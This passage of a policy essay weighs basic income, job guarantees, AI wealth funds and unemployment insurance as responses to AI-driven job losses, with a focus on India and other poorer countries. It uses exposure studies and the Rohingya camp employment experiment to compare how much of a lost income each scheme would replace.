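By 2026, AI had revived the debate. In *From NYAY to AI*, Khar (2026) points to the loss of entry-level jobs in information technology and to youth protests over unemployment. In the 2019 election, the Congress party promised Rs 72,000 a year to the poorest fifth of families, without much success at the polls. Since then, parties on both sides have won votes with cash for women. Tamil Nadu, for example, pays Rs 1,000 a month to more than 13 million women who head households and meet income and asset tests. Khar wants to merge such schemes, and many subsidies, into a single universal basic income (UBI). A UBI would reach an unmarried programmer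 who had just lost a well-paid job, which neither the Congress plan nor the payments to women would reliably do, but it would replace only a very small part of the lost salary.

### Who now links cash to AI

In April 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called for a "universal high income", paid by US federal cheques, as the best remedy for unemployment caused by AI (The Washington Times, 2026). He argued that the payments would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would make the supply of goods grow far more than the supply of money. This could be true in a country where output rose that much, but a poor country that printed money for the same payments without such growth would drive up prices.

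Musk has said little about how a universal high income would work, according to Fortune (2026). By September he was arguing at a White House event that AI would transform jobs and increase demand for human labour (Hilotin, *Elon Musk*, 2026). If he is right, the case for a universal high income as unemployment relief is much weaker.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was once among the best-known supporters of UBI. In the spring of 2026 he said that he believed in it less than before and that a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need", according to the newsletter writer Nicolle Weeks. He now prefers collective ownership of company shares or computing power. TechSpot reported that he had earlier suggested "universal basic compute", which would give everyone part of a future model's computing capacity to use, sell or give away.

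Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects a large part of the workforce to need long-term income support if AI permanently lowers demand for labour. Knight, in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026), quotes him suggesting a UBI funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

BIEN has promoted basic income for decades, and its reasons do not depend on AI. Mureithi, whose articles for the network express a personal view, wants payments to start before any wave of layoffs, alongside public services and worker protections. Mureithi also warns that technology companies could use a basic income to win public acceptance of disruption while keeping the ownership and the profits. That risk is a good reason to examine who would control the money, but the cash would still be just as useful to the person receiving it.

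Germany's digital minister and chancellor have both discussed a basic income in response to AI's effects on work, but neither has put forward a plan to pay one. Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, said in March 2026 that an unconditional basic income could become part of the answer to AI's effects on jobs. Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* reports that in October he dropped the term as too loaded but said he would still look closely at the concept. He proposed taxing AI revenue to pay for retraining and restructuring the labour market, rather than for a basic income. In November, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said he saw many drawbacks to a basic income, but that AI would change work so fundamentally that Germans would have to think about such questions, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* (2026).

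### Basic income, dividends and shares

Altman's change of mind is about who bears the risk. Under a basic income, the government promises a fixed sum and has to find the money even in bad years. A dividend pays out part of some income or return, so it rises and falls with that amount. Shares owned outright may pay nothing for years, but they may also gain value, and the owner can sell them if the rules allow.

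The names of these proposals can mislead. Ray's "universal basic share" and the inclusive growth dividend are payments linked to GDP and would not give recipients ownership of anything. In *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (2026), Mureithi describes an "automation dividend" that would use a tax on part of AI's productivity gains to fund an income floor for affected workers, which is closer to a targeted benefit than to a UBI.

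OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and does not specify where the money would come from. Altman has elsewhere suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. In July 2026 he was reportedly suggesting a 5 per cent stake in leading AI companies for a US fund, according to Moon in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a 50 per cent stake.

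The stake would have to be very large to provide an income. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI's value at $850 billion. Five per cent of that is $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million Americans. If the fund earned and paid out 4 per cent a year, each person would receive $5 a year. The same stake in ten companies of that size would pay each person $50 a year.

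Such a fund would also pay Americans, but many of the workers at risk live elsewhere. Mureithi names Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines, which have large workforces in outsourcing and customer service. A dividend linked to their own GDP would shrink if foreign clients cancelled contracts, just when more people needed it. Shares in foreign AI companies might rise at such a time and provide some insurance, but the government would have to buy them with money it could have paid out as cash.

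## The case for using both, or unemployment insurance instead

Some economists would have governments guarantee work for some people and income for others. Others would choose between the two based on how many jobs AI eliminates, and still others would rely on unemployment benefits and the rest of an ordinary welfare state. This last approach is the hardest of the three to apply in India, where most workers have never had unemployment insurance.

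### Cash for everyone and jobs for some

Kasy and Lehner defend unconditional cash but do not think it can replace guaranteed work. In their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, they call the two policies complements because each solves a problem that the other largely does not.

Cash gives people security and more control over their lives, but it does not by itself give them a daily routine, colleagues, or a sense that other people value what they do. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda called these the latent benefits of work, as distinct from the pay. Someone with friends and a settled life may get more from the security of a basic income, while someone who has been out of work for years may have lost most of these benefits and may get more from a job.

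Kasy and Lehner therefore propose a basic income as a general floor and a job guarantee as a targeted tool for people who lack social contact, structure and recognition. For a clerk who loses her job to AI, this suggests providing money straight away and a guaranteed job if months pass without an offer.

The argument fits the results of the Austrian and German trials that its proponents helped to evaluate. But the Austrian trial offered jobs to the long-term unemployed, while the German one paid cash to a wider population. Neither trial compared the two policies on the same people, so the claim that the long-term unemployed would do better with a job than with the same amount of cash is still partly a guess.

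It is also unclear how a poor country would identify the people who need a job for more than the pay. Austria could select people by how long they had been unemployed, but India has no reliable record of this for most workers. India could instead open the worksites to everyone and let people decide. With a cash floor, fewer people would come out of desperation, and those who came would be more likely to want the work itself.

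A government that does both still has to divide one budget between them. At about Rs 2,500 a person, Ghatak and Muralidharan's inclusive growth dividend would cost Rs 25 lakh a year in a village of 1,000 people. At Rs 327 a day, the same money would pay wages for about 7,600 days of work, enough to give 61 households their full 125 days. A government could use Kasy and Lehner's scheme to decide who should get what, but not whether to spend the next Rs 25 lakh on a small payment to everyone or on nearly Rs 41,000 each for 61 households.

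A simpler way to combine the policies is to let each unemployed person choose. Edwards (2026) suggests that American workers could opt into public employment instead of unemployment benefits, perhaps in an expanded AmeriCorps (the national service programme) or as census staff. This avoids the objection to work requirements, since anyone who prefers the benefit can take it. But most Indian workers would not get this choice if it were limited to people who qualify for unemployment benefits.

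### Letting the size of the shock decide

Nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate, or how long the losses will last. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), written for the United States, therefore matches policies to the unemployment rate. Its main measures are as follows.

| Unemployment | Income support | Support for paid work |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 per cent | Investment accounts for every citizen; wage insurance | Training grants; tax credits for companies that retrain and keep staff |
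| About 10 per cent | Longer unemployment insurance; monthly relief for people it does not reach | Higher relief payments for people who take jobs in fields short of workers |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possibly including a basic income or ownership shares | Much more public spending on jobs that involve working with people |

Wage insurance tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a worse-paid job. American evidence suggests that it gets people back to work, though Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany are less encouraging. The investment accounts need years to grow, so Anthropic wants to start them early. They would do little for anyone who lost a job soon after the accounts opened.

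At 10 per cent unemployment, the relief payments would go to people who had used up their insurance and to new jobseekers who had searched for some time without finding work. Recipients who took jobs in areas such as child care, health care or restoring ecosystems would get more. This comes close to combining cash and jobs, because people could receive the basic payment without taking such a job. It is not a job guarantee, since applicants would still need to find an opening.

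Anthropic does not propose a job guarantee at any level of unemployment. It focuses mostly on money because it considers financial support the easier problem to solve, but it insists that "there is dignity in work". In the worst case, it would spend part of the gains from AI on services that are short of staff, which would also keep paid work available for people who want it. The company accepts that wanting to preserve paid work rests on a value judgement, and says that the staff shortages are reason enough for the spending. It is even more cautious about a basic income, which it lists as a candidate for further research but does not yet advocate.

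With this approach, a government need not commit to a very expensive policy before it knows whether it needs one. But it may find out too late, because a ministry cannot build a payment system in the month that unemployment reaches 10 per cent. Anthropic therefore wants governments everywhere to start work on identity and payment systems now, and points out that only 52 per cent of the world's people have any social protection. Some of the early measures could also do harm if demand for labour never recovered, because they tie income more closely to employment.

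Anthropic sells the technology that may cause the job losses, so it has an interest in remedies that let companies keep adopting AI. But it says it would support rules to slow displacement if unemployment reached about 10 per cent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it commits $200 million to research on economic policies, including large trials, and $150 million to an early-career fellowship programme.

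AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* also divides its proposals into phases, but its options for the first phase include job guarantees, in the form of temporary public employment, alongside larger unemployment benefits. Phased plans can therefore differ on when to offer guaranteed work, or whether to offer it at all.

The unemployment rate is also a poor trigger in a country where few people can afford to be unemployed. Suppose 1,000 people in an Indian town want work and 50 have none. Companies then lay off 100 office staff. Eighty of them soon start driving rickshaws, selling vegetables or helping in a relative's shop, because they have no benefit to live on while they search. The unemployment rate rises only from 5 to 7 per cent, even though a tenth of the workforce lost their jobs and most of them now earn much less.

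Anthropic would also watch wages and underemployment, which would pick up more of this, but surveys of informal earnings take time. Applications for guaranteed work might give an earlier warning in rural areas, but only if officials recorded every request, which they often did not do under NREGA.

### The DeepMind assessments

Another response to uncertainty is to look for a policy that would do reasonably well whatever happens. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. They wrote the essay for the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by Google researchers. Its essays do not represent Google's official view. Jacobs and Imas judge each policy by its effects on people's agency and democratic power, its effects on welfare and resilience, how feasible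 it is, and how well it would last across scenarios.

These criteria can conflict: a job guarantee, for example, might do well on agency and badly on feasibility.

A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 policies using an automated method with multiple software agents. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around cash payments through a negative income tax, with government support for selected industries. The method can compare many policies across many scenarios, but its ranking is a set of judgements, not evidence that any of the policies worked.

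Under a negative income tax, the tax office pays people whose income is below a certain level, and pays them less as they earn more. If G is the payment to someone with no income, y is earned income and t is the rate at which the payment falls, a person receives

P = G − t × y

until the payment reaches zero. Suppose G is Rs 5,000 a month and t is one half. A labourer who earns Rs 6,000 a month receives Rs 2,000, and someone who earns Rs 10,000 or more receives nothing. This costs much less up front than paying everyone Rs 5,000, and recipients keep half of anything extra they earn.

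The formula works only if the tax office knows y. A labourer who takes her wages in cash could report no income and receive Rs 5,000 instead of Rs 2,000. If most informal workers did the same, India would pay something close to a UBI, at far more than the planned cost. The policy could therefore be one of the riskier choices for India, even though it might be the safest for the United States.

### Why some economists would keep the ordinary welfare state

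In a poll by the research firm Blue Rose, 54 per cent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17 per cent preferred direct income support. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies and the welfare state*, thinks the search for new policies is a mistake. Market economies pay people for their labour and their wealth, but children, old people and many carers have little of either. Welfare states have supported people in this position for decades, and AI would put more people in it.

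Bruenig notes that Americans move from employment to joblessness over 60 million times a year. Generous unemployment benefits could make these moves relatively painless if families also had child allowances, health care and education that did not depend on a job. Taxes would fund these benefits and services, and wider public ownership would limit the concentration of wealth. On this view, a technology that raises output while using less labour makes a welfare state easier to afford.

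He also doubts that a few AI companies will capture most of the gains. Their customers can switch between hundreds of models, including free ones that are nearly as good as the best, and this should keep prices low. If he is right, a dividend from AI companies' profits would be small, and governments would do better to tax the whole economy.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes a related case for strengthening unemployment insurance before building anything new. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested a decade ago that nobody should train as a radiologist any more, but demand for radiologists has since grown, so a special subsidy for them would have gone to the wrong people. Unemployment insurance does not require a forecast, because it pays whoever loses a job, for whatever reason. The article accepts that the American system leaves gaps and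 struggled badly during the pandemic.

One reader objected that unemployment insurance would pay nothing to students who never got a first job or to people who quit to try something else. Removing the requirements to have held a job and not to have quit it, along with the time limit and the duty to apply for jobs, would turn the insurance into a UBI. This is a good objection if AI leaves few jobs to apply for, but it matters less if most people find new work within a few months.

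In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, the economist Robert Litan (2026) would add protection designed for AI, and he estimates the cost of a scheme to protect workers from disruption in the labour market. Insurance can spend more on each person who needs it than a universal payment can, because most people will not claim in a given year. But "transition" implies that workers will have another job to move to, and any insurance becomes less affordable as more people need support at once or need it for longer.

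### Unemployment insurance in an informal economy

These proposals rely on institutions that rich countries already have. In India, the first problem for unemployment insurance would be contributions. Suppose that in a workforce of 1,000, 50 people are out of work and each should receive Rs 5,000 a month. If the other 950 all contributed, they would each pay Rs 263 a month. But in lower-middle-income countries such as India, only about 17 per cent of workers have formal jobs. If only those 158 or so people paid for everyone's benefits, each would owe about Rs 1,580 a month, and many employers would have a strong reason to move staff into informal work.

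Insurers normally avoid this by paying only people who have contributed. Such insurance would still help some of the workers most exposed to AI, such as bank clerks and software testers on a company payroll. But AI could put many of them out of work at once. If 160 formal workers insured one another and 8 were out of work, the other 152 would again pay Rs 263 each. If AI put 40 out of work, the remaining 120 would each pay Rs 1,667. A government could cover the shortfall from taxes, as rich countries do in recessions.

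Tax funding could also extend the benefit to informal workers, but officials would then have to verify that each applicant had a job, lost it through no fault of her own and had not found another. A bank can confirm that it dismissed a clerk, but none of the dozen households that hire a mason in a year can confirm much about his employment, and a friend could easily pose as one of them. A tailor whose orders fall by half has not lost her job, although she may be worse off than the clerk. Wage insurance would be even harder to run, because officials would need to check both the old wage and the new one.

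Public works and universal cash both avoid most of the difficulty of checking who is out of work. Someone digging a canal all day cannot be at another job, so the government has less to check. Nobody has to prove a job loss to receive a universal payment. This advantage is separate from any argument about dignity or freedom, and it matters little in countries where employers report every wage to the tax office.

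Child allowances and pensions, which are also part of Bruenig's welfare state, would be easier to adopt in developing economies because officials mainly need to check a person's age. A grandmother's pension might keep her household fed after her son lost his job, but a young programmer living alone in Bengaluru would get nothing from such a pension.

Paying for these benefits would be harder, though. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* says affluent democracies already use taxes and safety nets widely, within the limits of scarce resources, and predicts that automation will ease those limits. That is plausible for a country where automation raises taxable income. But if an American company replaces its support centre in Bengaluru with AI, much of the saving goes to the company and its customers, while India loses the wages and the tax on them. A tea seller outside the building loses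 her customers too, and unemployment insurance funded by payroll contributions would not cover her.

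## Whom AI displaces in poorer countries, and which scheme would reach them

Most estimates of how many jobs AI threatens would miss a tea seller who loses her customers when a nearby customer support centre closes. Economists usually start from AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or change. AI could do or change little of the tea seller's work, so she counts as barely exposed, even though her customers have some of the most exposed jobs in India.

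### Exposure by income, sex and place

In *The Exposure of Workers to Artificial Intelligence in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Demombynes, Langbein and Weber (2025) used an index that rates how far AI applications overlap with the abilities each occupation requires. They rescaled the index to run from 0 to 100 and matched it to detailed occupations in labour surveys from 25 countries with a combined population of 3.5 billion. Dancers score 0, roofers 10, payroll clerks 95 and financial managers 100.

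On the exposure scale, the average worker scored 37 in low-income countries, 44 in lower-middle-income countries (which include India), 49 in upper-middle-income countries and 63 in high-income countries. Only 12 per cent of workers in low-income countries and 15 per cent in lower-middle-income countries had highly exposed jobs.

A high score could mean that AI will take over a payroll clerk's tasks, help her do more of them, or change what her job involves, as the same economists explain in the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. The World Bank's later *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) tries to separate these outcomes. It reports that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income countries. AI could make workers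 much more productive in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies, not far below the 18.7 per cent in rich ones.

Estimates based on American job descriptions probably overstate exposure to AI in poorer countries. *Disruption without Dividend* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) found that workers there do far fewer of the analytical tasks that generative AI targets, even in occupations that count as highly exposed. A clerk who spends most of her day stamping forms and dealing with visitors has less work that AI could take over. Lewandowski, Madon and Park adjusted for such differences across 108 countries and still found a wide gap in exposure between rich and poor ones.

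On the other hand, the index behind the World Bank scores dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and AI can now do much more. *India's Jobs in Transition* (Ahmed, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ashoka University, compared that index and a newer one with records of how people use AI and found correlations of 0.76 and 0.84. The ranking of occupations therefore seems to have held up well, even if the scores are out of date.

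Poor infrastructure also limits what AI can do. About 41 per cent of workers in low-income countries have no electricity at home, compared with 5 per cent in lower-middle-income countries. But the lack of infrastructure protects farmers more than clerks. Dawn, reporting on the study by Gmyrek and colleagues, said that workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, while many of those it could help lack reliable internet. A poor country could therefore lose office jobs before its farmers and shopkeepers gain much from AI.

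Women are more exposed than men because more of them do office work. The gap is widest in upper-middle-income countries, where the share of women in highly exposed jobs is 14 percentage points above the share of men. It is small in low-income countries, where most people of both sexes do manual work. Age makes little difference in developing countries. Location matters more. In low-income countries, 62 per cent of rural workers have low exposure, compared with 19 per cent of urban workers.

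The pattern in India is similar. Ahmed and colleagues found that women are more exposed than men, and workers aged 24 to 35 slightly more exposed than other age groups. The most exposed states include Maharashtra, Karnataka and Telangana, which have large cities and many office jobs. The least exposed include Bihar, Jharkhand and Uttar Pradesh. India's job guarantee is therefore available mainly where AI directly threatens the fewest jobs.

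### What has happened to jobs so far

In India, high exposure to AI has not yet meant fewer jobs. Between 2018-19 and 2025, the country added 24 lakh (2.4 million) software, database and network professionals and 7.4 lakh keyboard operators, a group that includes typists and data entry clerks. The most exposed fifth of occupations grew more slowly than the least exposed fifth, such as construction labour and cleaning, but faster than moderately exposed occupations, which barely grew.

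The median real wage of technicians and associate professionals, however, fell by about 20 per cent between 2018 and 2025. Ahmed and colleagues think this might partly reflect AI, but more than half of that period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and a surplus of graduates could have had the same effect. Comparing 2018 with 2025 could also hide a recent fall in hiring.

Job advertisements give an earlier signal. Generative AI has reduced monthly listings in South Asia by about 20 per cent for the white-collar jobs most exposed to it and easiest to replace, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). The fall in hiring was larger at the local branches of multinational companies than at purely local firms. A study of online job postings found no statistically clear overall effect across low- and middle-income countries, so the losses seem to be concentrated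 in a few occupations and places.

When employers advertise fewer jobs because of AI, people looking for their first job are harmed more than established clerks. A new graduate who has never been employed has no layoff notice to show an official and no past wage for an insurer to replace. A scheme limited to "workers displaced by AI" would leave her out, but a job guarantee or a UBI would not.

India's information technology (IT) industry employs about 5.8 million people, and recent reports conflict on whether its workforce is growing. The five largest IT services companies added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). Experts quoted in Das's *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (2026) cautioned that the hiring did not necessarily mean steady demand had returned.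 But Mathrubhumi's *Indian IT Headcount Falls 3% in 2026 as Exits Outpace New Hires* (2026) cites data from the staffing company Xpheno that show headcount shrinking at major companies. The two counts may cover different companies and periods.

Business Today's *Tech layoffs in India in 2026* (2026) puts the year's job cuts at over 18,000, including cuts by global technology companies. Even if AI caused all of them, which is unlikely, they would equal only about 0.3 per cent of the industry's workforce. Slower hiring and weaker pay affect many more people. The industry's staff costs grew 19 per cent in 2022-23 but only 5 per cent in 2024-25, according to Outlook Business' *How AI's Productivity Boom Could Trigger a Consumption Crisis in India*. Sangeetha G's *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past* (2026) reports that the rating agency Crisil expects little net hiring this financial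 year or next.

The Philippines depends more heavily on call centres. About 1.3 million people there work in business process outsourcing, which includes customer support and back-office work for foreign companies. The country's exports of digitally delivered services grew from $4.2 billion in 2005 to $29.4 billion in 2023, according to the Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). These figures show how much the country could lose, but they don't show that it has lost jobs yet.

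So far, AI has often made call-centre staff more productive. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, describes a study of 5,179 customer-service agents, most of them outside the United States. With an AI assistant, they resolved 14 per cent more problems on average, and novices resolved 34 per cent more. At the average rate, about 88 agents with the assistant could do the work of 100 without it, so employment would hold steady only if cheaper support brought in about 14 per cent more work. AI that handles calls on its own would be a much bigger threat to jobs.

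### Three ways to lose an income

AI displaces workers most directly when a local employer automates their jobs. The employer might be a bank, an insurer or the government. The public sector provides 15 to 30 per cent of formal jobs in many developing economies, and much of its work is record-keeping. This automation is happening fairly slowly. In a World Bank survey of six developing countries, including India, about 10 per cent of formal firms used AI agents or automated workflows, compared with 24 per cent in the United States. A government can also retrain its own staff, for instance by moving a tax officer from data entry to audits.

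India's official economists warn in the Economic Survey's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* that if companies adopt AI too quickly, they could displace workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them, but that holding AI back could trap companies in low productivity. They favour controlling the pace of adoption.

That would do little for jobs that depend on foreign orders, because India cannot control how fast foreign clients adopt AI. The survey's economists also acknowledge this danger and say it could severely weaken the IT industry if companies adapt slowly.

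Foreign clients are already using AI to bargain for steep price cuts, and they increasingly pay for results instead of hours worked, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts as Clients Demand More* (2026). A contractor paid by the hour earns less if its programmers finish sooner, whereas one paid by results can keep the saving, at least until the client demands a lower price, and so has a stronger reason to use fewer programmers. Business Standard's *The great IT reset* (2026) says that companies that do not offer more AI-based services face a shrinking pool of older work and lower profit margins.

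The third way affects people whose own jobs AI cannot do. Someone who loses a formal job and has little saved may have to take up informal work and compete with the people already doing it.

Suppose 100 rickshaw drivers in an Indian town share Rs 50,000 of fares a day, or Rs 500 each. If 20 laid-off office workers start driving rickshaws and total fares stay the same, each of the 120 drivers earns about Rs 417, and the original 100 together lose about Rs 8,300 a day. If the office workers used to be their passengers, total fares will fall and the drivers will lose more. Cheaper rides might win back some customers, but probably not enough to restore everyone's income.

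None of these drivers has lost a job, and officials could hardly tell how much of their lost income was due to AI, so compensation for AI layoffs would miss them. A UBI would reach them automatically. A guarantee of work in towns would give some of them a reason to stop driving rickshaws, which would also help those who continued.

### How much of a lost wage each policy would replace

Under the 2025 Act, the minimum daily wage is Rs 300, according to IANS's *VB-G RAM G Act Takes Effect Nationwide with 10% Wage Hike* (2026). A household that worked all 125 days at that rate would earn Rs 37,500 a year, or an average of Rs 3,125 a month.

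Call-centre agents usually need more schooling than shop assistants but less specialised training than accountants or programmers. So their pay should usually fall between the medians that Ahmed and colleagues report for service and sales workers (Rs 328 a day) and for professionals (Rs 929 a day). At 25 working days a month, these medians come to Rs 8,200 and Rs 23,225.

A basic income of Rs 1,000 a month for each person is generous but plausible. Tamil Nadu already pays that much to many women. If GDP per person is about Rs 2.5 lakh, paying it to every Indian would cost nearly 5 per cent of GDP before any savings elsewhere. The table also includes Ghatak and Muralidharan's much cheaper inclusive growth dividend, at roughly Rs 2,500 a year for each person.

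| Support | Rs a month | Share of the lower wage | Share of the higher wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 days of guaranteed work for a household | 3,125 | 38% | 13% |
| Basic income of Rs 1,000 for one person | 1,000 | 12% | 4% |
| The same basic income for a household of four | 4,000 | 49% | 17% |
| Inclusive growth dividend for a household of four | 833 | 10% | 4% |

None of these would replace half of the lost wage. The actual gap is probably wider, because the two medians are adjusted for inflation and wages in current rupees are likely higher.

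Which scheme pays more depends on household size. A programmer living alone would get three times as much from the guarantee as from the basic income, if she could find a worksite and was willing to do manual labour. A family of four would get more from the basic income, Rs 4,000 rather than Rs 3,125, and its adults would be free to look for other work. But the family would already have been receiving the basic income before the layoff, so only the guaranteed work would add to its income afterwards.

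The lower-paid worker would lose income mainly because the guarantee covers only 125 days a year, while she used to work about 300. The daily wages are close, at Rs 300 and Rs 328. Extending the guarantee to the whole year would replace most of her wage but more than double the cost per household. Even then, the professional would lose about two-thirds of her pay.

### Guaranteed work in towns

Most call centres are in cities, which India's national job guarantee does not cover. Several Indian states have tried to fill that gap, starting with Kerala in 2010. Ethiopia has also run public works in its cities.

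The best-known Indian attempt was in Rajasthan. In September 2022, the state's Congress government launched a scheme named after Indira Gandhi that offered each urban household 100 days of work a year, on tasks such as cleaning streets, planting trees and restoring ponds. In 2023, the government raised this to 125 days and passed a law to guarantee a minimum income, through work in towns and villages and pensions for people who could not be expected to work. Congress lost power that December, leaving its rivals to decide how much work to provide.

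An urban guarantee like Rajasthan's would suit a rickshaw driver or a laid-off office cleaner. A call-centre agent could use it without moving to a village, but work such as sweeping streets would make little use of her skills and leave her less time for interviews.

Another Indian proposal comes closer to what a former call-centre agent might want. In 2020 Jean Drèze suggested giving "job stamps" to schools, hospitals, museums and other public institutions. Each stamp would let an institution employ someone for a day, and the government would pay the wage directly. A school could use its stamps to hire her for office work, instead of waiting for the city to design a project. Officials would need to make sure that institutions did not use the stamps to replace regular staff.

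Researchers at Azim Premji University in Bengaluru had made a more ambitious proposal in 2019. Alongside 100 days of ordinary work, they wanted to offer educated young people 150 days of training in a public workplace, at Rs 13,000 a month. This would be decent pay for a new graduate, but it would last only five months, which averages about Rs 5,400 a month over a year.

Care work could provide longer careers. The Center for Global Development expects most future jobs in poorer countries to be in local services, such as care, retail and hospitality, which are harder to automate or move abroad. India added at least 17 lakh nursing and midwifery associates between 2018-19 and 2025, and Ahmed and colleagues recommend training more people for such occupations. But a call-centre agent cannot qualify as a nurse in 125 days, and a basic income of Rs 1,000 a month would not support her while she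 studied unless her family could pay most of the cost.

The World Bank suggests giving displaced call-centre staff a single package of temporary income support, fast training and help finding a job. This would work only if there were jobs for them when the training ended, and it would work best for people on a formal payroll. The World Bank also wants firm end dates, so that the support does not become a permanent substitute for work. If AI kept reducing the number of office jobs, people would lose that support when they had no jobs to move into.

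### What a rural guarantee could still do

The 2025 Act is a poor safety net for programmers, but it could help many people who depend on their spending. Office workers in Bengaluru support cooks, drivers, guards and builders, some of whom have families in distant villages. If one of these workers lost his job and returned to his village, his household could ask for guaranteed work there. Something similar happened in 2020, when demand for the older scheme rose sharply after the pandemic struck.

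A migrant who loses his job might not need to return home for his family to benefit from the job guarantee. Suppose a canteen cook in Bengaluru sends Rs 3,000 a month to his wife in a Bihar village, and the money stops when the office above the canteen closes. If his wife received all 125 days of guaranteed work at Rs 300 a day, she would earn an average of Rs 3,125 a month. If she had to give up 40 days of farm work at the same wage, her net gain would be Rs 2,125 a month. The guarantee could therefore make up for most of what the cook used to send home, though it would replace only a small part of a professional's salary.

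State exposure scores don't capture this connection. Few people in Bihar do jobs that AI could automate, but layoffs in Karnataka can still reduce the income of Bihari families. A rural job guarantee could therefore offset some of the effects of AI in states with low exposure scores, provided the village council actually supplied the work.

The tea seller could ask for work under the 2025 Act only if she still belongs to a rural household, not if her family moved to the city for good. She would have to go back for it, giving up her pitch and whatever customers remained. A basic income would reach her in the village or the city, and she could use the money to move her stall to a busier street.

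## Whether paid work gives people something that cash does not

Some people would prefer a job guarantee even where a basic income would pay a family more, because they believe a job gives people more than its wage.

The best-known version of this idea is Marie Jahoda's theory of latent benefits, which grew out of her research in Marienthal, an Austrian town where most people lost their jobs when the factory closed during the Great Depression. One woman who longed to go back to the factory said, "It's not only for the money". Jahoda later argued that a job meets five needs besides income: a structure to the day, regular activity, contact with people one would not otherwise meet, a part in a shared purpose and a recognised place in society.

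Ordinary surveys are a poor test of this theory, because depression can cost someone a job as well as result from losing one. To separate the effects of work and income, researchers need three randomly chosen groups: one with neither a job nor cash, one with cash, and one with a job that pays the same amount. If N, C and J are their average levels of well-being, then

J − N = (C − N) + (J − C)

J − N is the whole effect of the job. C − N is the effect of the money, and J − C is the effect of the work beyond its pay. If the work is exhausting or humiliating enough, J − C will be negative.

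### The experiment in the Rohingya camps

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, ran this test with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The Rohingya are an ethnic group from Myanmar, and most in the camps fled ethnic cleansing there in 2017. Bangladesh bars them from formal jobs, and military checkpoints make it risky to look for informal work outside the camps. Only 11 per cent of participants had worked in the previous month, and 78 per cent qualified as depressed on a standard questionnaire.

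The researchers picked five people aged 18 to 45 in each of 149 blocks of the camps, then randomly assigned each block to one of three groups. In 33 control blocks, participants received 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a five-minute survey. In another 33, they received 450 taka a week for the same survey. In the other 83, they worked an average of three days a week at 150 taka a day, so they also received an average of 450 taka a week. The researchers estimated that 450 taka was enough to at least double what a refugee could consume in a week.

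The job lasted eight weeks and took about two and a half hours per working day. Four times a day, workers walked around their block and recorded what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. They marked sheets of pictures, so people who could not read could do the job. The researchers told workers that aid organisations needed the information to plan services. They also checked the sheets for mistakes and could dock pay for bad work.

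The main outcome was an index of seven measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction and self-worth. The job raised this index by 0.21 points compared with the control group. Cash raised it by 0.06 points, which could easily be due to chance. The job therefore raised the index by about 0.15 points more than cash did, which is roughly 70 per cent of the job's effect.

The job also reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. That would move someone from the middle of the group to a better score than about 59 per cent of it. A year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers in the Bangladesh camps achieved an improvement of 0.15 SD. Workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, where they could hardly have faked better results to please an employer. Unlike most outcomes, life satisfaction rose significantly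 with cash as well as with work.

After the eight weeks, the researchers offered workers a surprise extra week at various rates of pay, including none. The published abstract by Hussam and colleagues reports that 66 per cent were willing to give up cash payments and work for free. The working paper gives slightly different figures. About 70 per cent would work unpaid, and 55 per cent would do so even if they could instead have 200 taka for answering a short survey. The average participant had about 200 taka in savings when the experiment began.

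Some workers may have hoped that their loyalty would lead to another job. To test this, the researchers gave half the participants a certificate they could show to employers. The certificate made no difference to their well-being. Six weeks after the experiment, former workers were no more likely than cash recipients to have a job or expect one. But the people choosing whether to work for one more week had just earned eight weeks' wages, and they might have chosen differently if they had needed the money for food.

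The benefits of work beyond its pay seemed to be larger for men. Men's depression scores improved a lot with the job and got slightly worse with cash alone, while women's improved modestly with either. When asked to rank themselves against the person who brought most value to their family, men ranked themselves higher with the job and lower with only the cash. Women ranked themselves higher with either. Cash, with or without a job, also strengthened women's belief that they should have a say in household decisions. These differences between men and women are only suggestive, because women were less than a third of the sample and all the married ones had their husbands' permission to take part.

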